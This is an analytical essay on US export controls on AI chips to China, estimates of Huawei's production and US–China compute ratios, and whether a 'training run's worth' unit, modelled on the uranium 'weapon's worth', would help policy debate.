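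A country that signed an agreement with Washington could have its limit doubled, small orders did not count toward the limit, and companies that met security conditions could get larger allocations. BIS said the rule would counter "serious circumvention" by countries of concern, and Alan Estevez, who then headed BIS, spoke of ensuring "responsible diffusion" of the technology. The rule was based on the assumptions that chips in third countries could end up serving China and that the United States should keep the largest clusters at home or with allies.

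Nvidia objected that the rule would weaken American competitiveness, and governments in the middle group resented being placed there. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Shortly before that date, the Trump administration announced in a press release that it would rescind the rule, saying that it burdened companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries. The legal work took much longer, and the White House was still reviewing a final rule on the subject in February 2026, as Chemical Facility Security News (2026) reported.

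The limit would have become outdated quickly in any case. In September 2024 the largest AI data center in the world had about 100,000 H100-equivalents, so the limit for a whole country was half the capacity of that one site. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest data center has doubled every seven months since then, and by November 2026 the limit would have been less than a twentieth of the capacity of Colossus 2. Horinger alone exceeds the limit by 60 percent. BIS could have raised the limit, but would have had to do so often to keep it equally strict.

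### How many chips Huawei could make

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, Estevez's successor, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, put the figure at 805,000, including 653,000 of the 910C.

The two counts may not cover the same thing, since Kessler was describing production capacity and SemiAnalysis was counting chips shipped. Huawei could ship more than it made because it had obtained a reserve of processors from TSMC, the leading Taiwanese manufacturer, through an intermediary. SemiAnalysis also expected SMIC, the Chinese company that now makes Huawei's processors, to have room to expand. SMIC had a low success rate with such large processors and gave them a fairly small part of its capacity, but it could change that quickly.

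In the argument over exports, a high figure supported Nvidia's position that American restrictions would cost it sales and achieve little, because Huawei could supply China by itself. Huawei also had reasons to encourage this belief. In August 2025 one of its executives said that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American limits, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. A low figure suggested that the restrictions were working, although Kessler himself warned Congress not to take too much comfort from it.

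The dispute over how many chips Huawei has matters less once the chips are converted to compute. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, calculates that even 800,000 chips in 2025 would give Huawei only about 5 percent of Nvidia's compute. With 200,000 such chips, the share would be a little over 1 percent, a difference of about four percentage points.

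The same article also says that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would not bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's output. This is hard to reconcile with the 5 percent figure. A hundred times 5 percent is five times Nvidia's 2025 output, so Nvidia's output would have to grow more than tenfold in two years for the claim to hold. At the recent industry rate of 2.5-fold a year, it would grow about sixfold. The claim does hold if Huawei starts from Kessler's 200,000 chips. Readers who accept the higher estimate can rely on the 5 percent figure but not on the hundredfold claim.

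Later data favor the higher estimate. According to Epoch AI sales figures cited by Cottier and Bye, Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips and 600,000 of its 910B chips by the end of March 2026. Those totals would be hard to reach if Huawei made only 200,000 chips in 2025. But Epoch AI relies partly on analysts' reports, so its figures are not fully independent support for SemiAnalysis's estimate.

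In the summer of 2025, the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell the H20 to China again without waiting for an agreed count, arguing in part that Chinese customers would otherwise turn to Huawei.

Since then, attention has moved from the number of chips to the memory they need. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. The share could fall to around 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. In that year, Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that AI chips require, and to get nine times as much compute from each gigabyte, for a combined advantage of 99 times. On this path, Huawei could sell more chips every year and still fall further behind. The forecast depends heavily on memory supply, but Epoch AI thinks that even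 if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply in 2028, it would reach only 11 percent of Nvidia's output.

### What exports would do to the American lead

In 2025 the case for restricting exports came to depend more on total compute than on the quality of each side's models. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year, and argued that the larger American advantage was having far more and better chips. If so, selling chips to China would directly give away that advantage.

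In October 2025, Nvidia hoped to sell China the B30A, a reduced version of its best chip. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that month that the United States would gain 31 times as much AI compute as China in 2026 if the government banned all AI chip exports to China and none were smuggled. If the government approved the B30A, the ratio would fall to less than four. The institute also argued that the chip's weaker specification would offer no protection, because a cluster of B30As would cost only about 20 percent more than a cluster of B300s with the same performance, and the Chinese state could pay the difference.

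Both ratios compare compute gained in one year, so neither measures the American lead in total compute. The 31 is also a best case, because it assumes no smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total AI compute. The lower ratio depends on how many B30As Nvidia would sell and China would buy, which nobody could know in advance. Nvidia's broader reply was that refusing to sell would leave the Chinese market to Huawei and help Huawei improve.

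On 8 December 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, an older chip than the B30A with the same peak speed as an H100 and more memory. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. The comparison is easy to check in H100-equivalents. The 653,000 910Cs in the high estimate for 2025 come to about 500,000, a sixth of what three million H200s would provide. Three million would also exceed China's whole stock at the end of 2025, which was about two million if 660,000 was a third of it. The calculation's weak point is the figure of three million, which was an assumption about sales.

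The Institute for Progress added that selling H200s to China would also leave American customers with less compute. H200s need some of the same manufacturing capacity, memory and packaging as newer chips, and suppliers could not meet demand for any of these in 2026. About 75 percent of the world's AI compute is in the United States, so most of the newer chips that H200s displaced would have gone to American customers. Nvidia said its sales to China would not affect supply in the United States.

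The rule that followed in January 2026 dealt with this objection more directly than with the size of the lead. It replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains, and required exporters to certify that American customers had enough supply. Under the text in the Federal Register (2026), exporters must also show that production for China will not divert manufacturing capacity from American users. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of the amount shipped to customers in the United States.

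That limit counts chips of one model. If Nvidia sold a million H200s in the United States, it could sell up to 500,000 in China. The allowance would shrink if American buyers moved on to newer chips. The limit does not set a maximum for China's compute or a minimum for the American lead, so none of the ratios in the public debate can be used to check whether an exporter has complied.

More of these ratios appeared in 2026. David Feith, of the Hudson Institute, cited Institute for Progress estimates of 6.89 million B300-equivalents from the United States that year and between 62,000 and 160,000 from Huawei. In *America and China*, published by the Hoover Institution's Freedom Frequency, Dan Wang put the American lead at roughly seven times. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, put it at nine times.

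| Comparison | United States or Nvidia as a multiple of China or Huawei |
|---|---|
| New compute in 2026 if the B30A is sold (Institute for Progress) | less than 4 |
| All AI compute sold since 2022, by location (Epoch AI) | about 7 |
| National compute (Parrack) | 9 |
| Colossus 2 and Horinger (Cottier and Bye) | about 14 |
| Nvidia's and Huawei's output in 2026 (Somala and Bye) | about 25 |
| New compute in 2026 with no exports or smuggling (Institute for Progress) | 31 |
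| American and Huawei output in 2026 (Feith) | 43 to 111 |

Most of the spread arises because some ratios count the compute a country has and others count what it makes. China has bought or smuggled much of its compute, so it looks far weaker as a producer than as an owner. Production is the more useful measure of what export controls could still achieve, because it shows what China would be left with. The ratios near seven and nine are more relevant to what China can do with AI now.

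People who agreed on the ratio could still disagree about policy. Parrack uses the nine-to-one advantage to argue that the United States can slow the development of the most advanced AI and still keep its lead in compute, which it could turn into more AI researchers and workers. Others think the United States should press the same advantage while it lasts. Parrack also considers the objection, which applies to every national total, that China might pool its chips for one project while the United States might be unable to. American compute is divided among several competing companies, so each would have much less than a ninefold lead over a China that pooled its chips.

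### Chips outside China

A count by location also misses the chips that Chinese companies use in other countries. A company in Beijing can rent time on Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data center without importing anything. Epoch AI's estimates of smuggling leave out such use. Its *AI Chip Owners* notes that its figures track ownership and that most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use.

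BIS spent much of 2026 extending the rules to cover this gap. On 31 May, amid uncertainty about the rules (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026), it issued guidance that exporters need a license to send advanced chips to a company with headquarters in China or a Chinese parent, wherever that company is located. The requirement dated from 2023, but the withdrawal of the January 2025 framework had left exporters unsure whether it still applied, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

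A broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said the rule would stop companies from using remote computing in third countries to get around limits on chip shipments. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a license to supply advanced chips for data centers that provide "significant" compute to Chinese companies. They also need one for shipments to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, which the rule singles out because chips sent there might be moved on to China. Qualifying American-owned customers in those five countries are exempt.

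Some public evidence supports the concern about Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from the country in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though trade records alone cannot show what was in the servers.

The November rule addresses the same problem as the 2025 country limits, but without a national allowance. BIS now controls shipments to particular countries and computing for particular customers. These controls may not last in their present form. In *Recursive Self-Denial* (2 December 2026), Rhodium Group describes a choice between bargaining with China over the controls and enforcing them strictly, but thinks the government is more likely to do something in between.

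## What a single public unit for AI compute might do to policy discussion

China had roughly two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a figure that means as little to most people as Iran's 440.9 kg of uranium would without the conversion into bombs. The nearest counterpart to a weapon's worth would be a "training run's worth", the amount of computation used to train one well-known model. No government has adopted such a unit, so its effects on policy discussion can only be inferred, mostly from how the weapon's worth affected discussion of Iran.

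### Working out a training run's worth

Training a model takes an enormous number of simple arithmetic operations, and developers often keep the total secret. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains how the group can then work it out from the hardware. It multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and their utilization, which is the share of the peak speed that they actually reach. Dividing by the operations in a reference run gives a number of runs:

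chips × peak speed × utilization × time ÷ operations in the reference run

Take 100,000 H100-equivalents, about the capacity of the world's largest AI data center in September 2024. Each performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second (a 1 followed by 15 zeros). Over 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, at 40 percent utilization, they perform:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 7,800,000 = about 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. The 100,000 chips could do about 15 runs of that size in 90 days. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's AI company released in 2025, is about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and the chips could complete only about 0.6 of a run that size in the same 90 days.

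The count also depends on the length of the numbers used in training. The figure of 10¹⁵ is an H100's speed on 16-bit numbers, while the H100-equivalent is based on its speed on 8-bit numbers. A developer who trained entirely at 8 bits might get up to twice as many operations from the same hardware, and Epoch AI counts each operation equally whatever the length of the numbers. Mixing the two speeds would be the same kind of mistake as dividing a weight of uranium hexafluoride by 42 kg.

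Epoch AI puts typical utilization in large training runs at 30 to 50 percent. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes only 15 to 35 percent for the main training of two Chinese companies' models. The companies' H800 chips match the H100's peak speed but have slower memory and connections. At 15 percent utilization, the example's count falls from 15 GPT-4 runs to between five and six. The count also depends on the choice of a 90-day period. It would triple over nine months, which is about when Epoch AI finds that a run stops being worthwhile.

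### Which run to divide by

The choice of reference run matters more than any of those choices. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If the largest runs have grown at that rate since Grok 4, one finishing in December 2026 would take about 5 × 10²⁷ operations, and the 100,000 chips would come to 0.06 of that run.

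That last figure is a projection, and individual models depart from the trend. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI got more from extra work after the initial training. But Grok 4 is unlikely to hold the record for long. According to SpaceX's share prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), the company was training Grok 5 at its Colossus 2 data center that spring. Epoch AI now estimates the site's capacity at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. If all of that capacity were used for one run at 40 percent utilization, it could repeat the whole Grok 4 computation in under ten days.

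Laws and draft treaties supply other possible denominators. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes the European Union's rule, which presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and an American reporting rule, since revoked, that applied above 10²⁶. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares proposals for international agreements on AI. Four of them would ban training above fixed amounts that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations.

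| Reference | Operations | What 100,000 H100-equivalents could do in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest proposed ban | 10²⁴ | about 310 runs |
| EU threshold | 10²⁵ | 31 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 15 |
| Former US reporting threshold | 10²⁶ | 3 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 0.6 |
| Loosest proposed ban | 10²⁷ | 0.3 |
| Projected largest run, December 2026 | 5 × 10²⁷ | 0.06 |

In early 2025, analysts estimated that the same Iranian uranium was enough for anywhere from five to 17 weapons. For AI compute, the highest count is about 5,000 times the lowest, even when everyone agrees on the number of chips.

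The compute estimates for the reference runs are uncertain. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example of its least certain kind of estimate, where the true value could be up to 31 times higher or lower. Taken literally, that means the 15 runs could be anything from half a run to about 460. Epoch AI has firmer figures for some models, such as 4.6 × 10²⁶ for Grok 3. When a developer publishes too little, the group infers the computation from the model's test scores, so the reference run partly measures how good the model is. Epoch AI's checks found these estimates off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

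Koopmanschap and Barten describe a compute threshold as the amount above which a violation becomes possible, which is close to the IAEA's definition of an SQ. The IAEA has kept its values since 1977, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect that a compute threshold would have to fall, because better algorithms let developers reach the same dangerous capability with less computation. A unit based on danger would therefore shrink, while one based on the newest model would grow. The same chips would count as more units each year under the first definition and fewer under the second, so anyone who says "enough for one run" would have to specify which kind of run they mean.

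A threshold can also be far below the compute needed for any run that people worry about. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, covers any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents. On the assumptions above, 16 of them would need about five years to reach the 10²⁴ operations at which the treaty's ban begins. Inspectors are meant to use the threshold to decide where to look. If journalists divided China's chips by 16 and announced 125,000 "treaty clusters", they would be turning an inspection unit into a tally, as happened with the SQ.

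### Uranium, centrifuges and chips

People who compare AI chips to fissile material are mostly thinking about controlling the supply. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made the comparison in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) considers nuclear weapons and AI more different than alike, but acknowledges that both depend on finite physical inputs that few states have. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. They think this concentration would make it feasible to track every new AI chip from the factory, or to stop production altogether.

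AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI has no input as easy to withhold as plutonium or enriched uranium, and that compute is only the closest thing to one. The technology analyst Ben Thompson, as summarized by TBPN Digest (2026), objects that governments can track and intercept fissile material but not a finished model, which is software. This objection applies less to tracking chips, which are physical objects in large buildings, than to counting them, because someone could copy a finished model to a country that never had the chips to train it.

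Even if governments could control chips as tightly as uranium, the two would be hard to count the same way. Making a bomb uses up its uranium, so 42 kg at 60 percent can supply one SQ only once. The 100,000 chips that do 0.6 of a Grok 4 run in one quarter can do another 0.6 in the next, or about two and a half runs in a year, so a number of chips can be converted into runs only for a given period. The chips can also change users. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists three companies using the site. One of them, Anthropic, pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for capacity there and at a neighboring site, under agreements that either side can end with 90 days' notice.

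Neufeld (2026), a blogger, offers a better analogy, in which compute corresponds to centrifuges and the model to enriched uranium. Centrifuges, like chips, can be reused, and analysts use them to estimate a breakout time, not a number of bombs. By that reasoning, a count of chips should also be converted into a time. The 100,000 chips would take about 145 days to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's. Like a breakout estimate, this assumes that the owner uses every machine for that one task.

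That assumption is less realistic for chips. Iran had no convincing civilian use for 60 percent uranium, whereas most AI chips serve customers. Epoch AI thinks the five best-resourced developers of advanced AI together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and much of that went to running models for users. Thompson thinks companies can sustain the enormous investment only by selling to everyone. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that shutting off AI compute could be very costly for the same reason. A government could requisition its country's chips for one training run, but it would have to take them from the companies and public services using them.

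The amount of compute used in training is also a poorer guide to what a model can do than the amount of uranium is to how many weapons can be made. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller ones. A developer can make up for a smaller training run by letting the model compute for longer on each answer. *Beyond Training* suggests that this might reduce the training needed for a capability from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁴. An analyst who counted training runs would miss such a model or count it as a hundredth of a run.

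Developing a model also takes far more compute than its final training run. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs accounted for about 10 percent of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, and 12 and 23 percent for the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data and unreleased models. If computation was proportional to spending, a developer starting from scratch would need four to ten times the compute of the final run to produce one model. A competitor who already knew what worked could need much less. So the comparison with fissile material is reasonable as an argument about controlling supply, but it doesn't justify dividing a country's chips by a fixed amount.

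### A shared vocabulary and a countdown

Even an arbitrary unit can improve a debate, which is why some critics of the SQ's size still defended it. Legislators now hear about megawatts in one briefing and B300-equivalents in the next. With a common unit, they could at least tell whether two witnesses disagreed about the number of chips or about what the chips could do.

However, compute has no institution like the IAEA that could fix the unit's value, and the amounts used in the obvious reference training runs are trade secrets that outsiders can only estimate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends keeping even the definition of AI compute flexible, which is sensible for a treaty that has to last. In public debate, a flexible definition would mean that two speakers a year apart could use the same word for different amounts.

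The weapon's worth also gave the Iranian debate a countdown, first to the 240 kg line and later as "one weapon's worth a month". A compute unit could be used the same way, though with less justification. On the assumptions of the worked example, China's two million H100-equivalents could do about 300 GPT-4 runs in 90 days, or 12 runs the size of Grok 4. Suppose that stock grew 2.6-fold in a year, the rate that Epoch AI's *Our latest work* gives for the world's compute. China's capacity would rise from 12 to 32 runs if the unit stayed at Grok 4, but fall from 12 to about six if the unit was the largest current run, which would be five times larger by then if the trend held. Newspapers could report that China's capacity had nearly tripled or that it had halved, depending on which unit they used.

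The uranium countdown measured how close Iran was to a widely feared event, having enough material for its first bomb. China has long had enough compute for one GPT-4 training run, and nothing notable happened when it reached that point. A countdown for compute would need an agreed endpoint, such as the smallest training run that could produce a model dangerous enough to justify a treaty. Proposed bans set limits that span a thousandfold range, which suggests that researchers are far from agreeing on one.

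In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) offers a measure closer to the breakout time of the 2015 nuclear deal. Gan, an economist, models two countries that agree to pause the development of more capable AI. The follower starts six months behind but would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped, because at first it gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader's ideas, and that help fades as the gap closes. This catch-up time is the basis for how much warning the leader would have if the follower secretly resumed work.

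Both countries keep installing chips during the pause, and Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so a follower that broke the agreement later would catch up sooner. After two years of full compliance, it would need only 5.7 months to catch up. In Gan's example, the agreement is worth its monitoring costs only while catching up would take at least 6.9 months, which is the case until month 18.9. Halving the monitoring costs extends this to month 31.8, and doubling them means the agreement isn't worth it even at the start. The plan Gan uses the model to test calls for a five-year pause.

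Gan chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism, not as estimates for real countries. The mechanism is still a reason for caution about any chip count used to monitor a pause. The 2015 deal capped Iran's centrifuges as well as its uranium, but a pause that capped only training would let both sides keep adding chips. An accurate count would then show the danger rising even if both sides complied.

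### Limits, advocacy and mistaken capability

Iran converted more of its 20 percent uranium as the stock approached Israel's line, though its motives remain disputed. A national limit on AI compute would probably lead to less adjustment of this kind. A single authority controlled Iran's stock, but a country's chips belong to many companies that buy them for their own reasons, and few governments could adjust the total so finely. Companies can more easily keep a single chip or model under a limit than governments can a national total, as Nvidia did with the H20. *Beyond Training* cites research showing that developers can get advanced capabilities while staying below a training threshold.

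Developers don't always try to stay below a compute threshold. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and another 22 that it could not confidently place below it. When crossing a threshold adds only a light burden, most developers will cross it if a better model is worth the trouble. A harder problem is that a limit expressed in training runs would change over time. If it allowed "one run the size of the largest current model", the allowance would grow fivefold a year. If it fixed the run at the size of Grok 4's, the limit would tighten in practice every month, as the Biden administration's import allowance would have done. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the EU can update its threshold but has set no formula for doing so.

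Readers of "ten bombs' worth" could easily conclude that Iran had ten bombs, or was about to. "Three hundred GPT-4s" invites a similar mistake, perhaps a worse one, because a country gains little from training the same model 300 times. But this mistake is easier to correct than the one about Iran. Outsiders had little way to judge Iran's work on a weapon, so they relied on the uranium count. They can test most AI models directly, and Epoch AI combines many test results into a single capability score. These tests are better evidence of how good China's AI is than a count of its chips. The count would matter mainly for forecasting, and for models that developers keep to themselves.

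Advocates could choose the count that best suited their policy. A supporter of tighter export controls could say that a shipment of 100,000 H100-equivalents would let China train 15 GPT-4s every quarter, while someone who wanted to sell the chips could say that they would not complete even one current training run. Both would be correct. Advocates would not necessarily choose counts this way, since the groups that estimated in 2025 how many bombs Iran's uranium could make did not obviously choose their methods to suit their policies. The risk seems greater for compute because the range of possible counts is much wider and companies have billions of dollars at stake.

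The choice of run makes no difference to a ratio, however. If the United States has seven times as much compute as China, it can do seven times as many runs of any size. A training-run unit would therefore add nothing to the argument over the American lead. It would instead shift attention to whether China has "enough", which depends on the choice of run. That shift may be the unit's most important effect. Iran's count also drew attention to whether there was enough for a bomb, but for uranium that was a reasonable question.

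### When the figure gets old

News organizations were still repeating the 440.9 kg figure 17 months after inspectors last saw the uranium. Compute figures go out of date even when observers keep their access. An undated summary from Epoch AI lists the largest known data center at about 700,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch put Colossus 2 at 1.11 million in August 2026 and 1.5 million in November, and it expects 1.82 million early in 2027. A journalist who relied on the summary would understate the capacity of the largest known data center by more than half.

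An old uranium figure may still be right if nobody has touched the material, but an old compute figure for a country whose compute is growing is almost certainly too low. Compute estimates draw on sales records, company accounts and satellite photographs, though, so no single decision could cut off the information as Iran's did, and the estimates would instead get worse gradually.

Less is also known about the world's AI chips than was known about Iran's uranium. On 13 June 2025 the IAEA knew Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent to within about a week's production. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, and had identified the buildings that held 15 percent. The effort covered only large sites, and a fuller search would find more. Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten expect on the order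 of a million chips to remain without a known owner, ten times as many as in the worked example.

### Publishing a less misleading number

A published count in training runs should at least state the number of chips, the date, the reference run, the utilization, the period, and a range, since this kind of information went missing in Iran's case. Epoch AI already provides some of these details for AI chips. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers use, in H100-equivalents with 90 percent intervals. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* also discloses that some developers' figures could change by 10 to 25 percent depending on who counts as the user of chips that run a model for a partner.

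A similar entry for China might read: "At the end of 2025, China had about 1.6 to 2.9 million H100-equivalents. If it used them for nothing else, it could do 4 to 23 training runs the size of Grok 4 in 90 days." The range for chips comes from Epoch AI's uncertainty about smuggling. The range for runs also allows for utilization between 15 and 50 percent, and is wide partly because it combines the extremes of both. It leaves out the uncertainty about Grok 4 itself.

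Most newspapers would print one end of that range or the middle. Reports on Iran dropped the caution about losses in further enrichment, and later the word "estimated", and there is no reason to expect more care with chips. The date and the period should therefore be part of the unit's name, where they are hardest to leave out. "Twelve 2025-size runs per quarter" is clumsy, but it shows readers that the figure is a rate and that the reference run dates from 2025. Publishing counts for an old and a new reference run side by side would make it harder for an advocate to pick one unnoticed.

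Chips resemble centrifuges more than uranium, so publishers could also report how long a country's largest data center would need to complete a named training run. This avoids adding up chips that belong to rival companies and mostly serve customers. Like a breakout estimate, it would miss any hidden site.

A law or treaty needs more safeguards than a newspaper article, because a misleading threshold stays in force. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold tenfold and review it periodically. Epoch AI projects that even a threshold of 10²⁶ would cover about 30 models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Reviewers would also have to decide whether the threshold is meant to cover the largest models, which calls for raising it, or the dangerous ones, which calls for lowering it.
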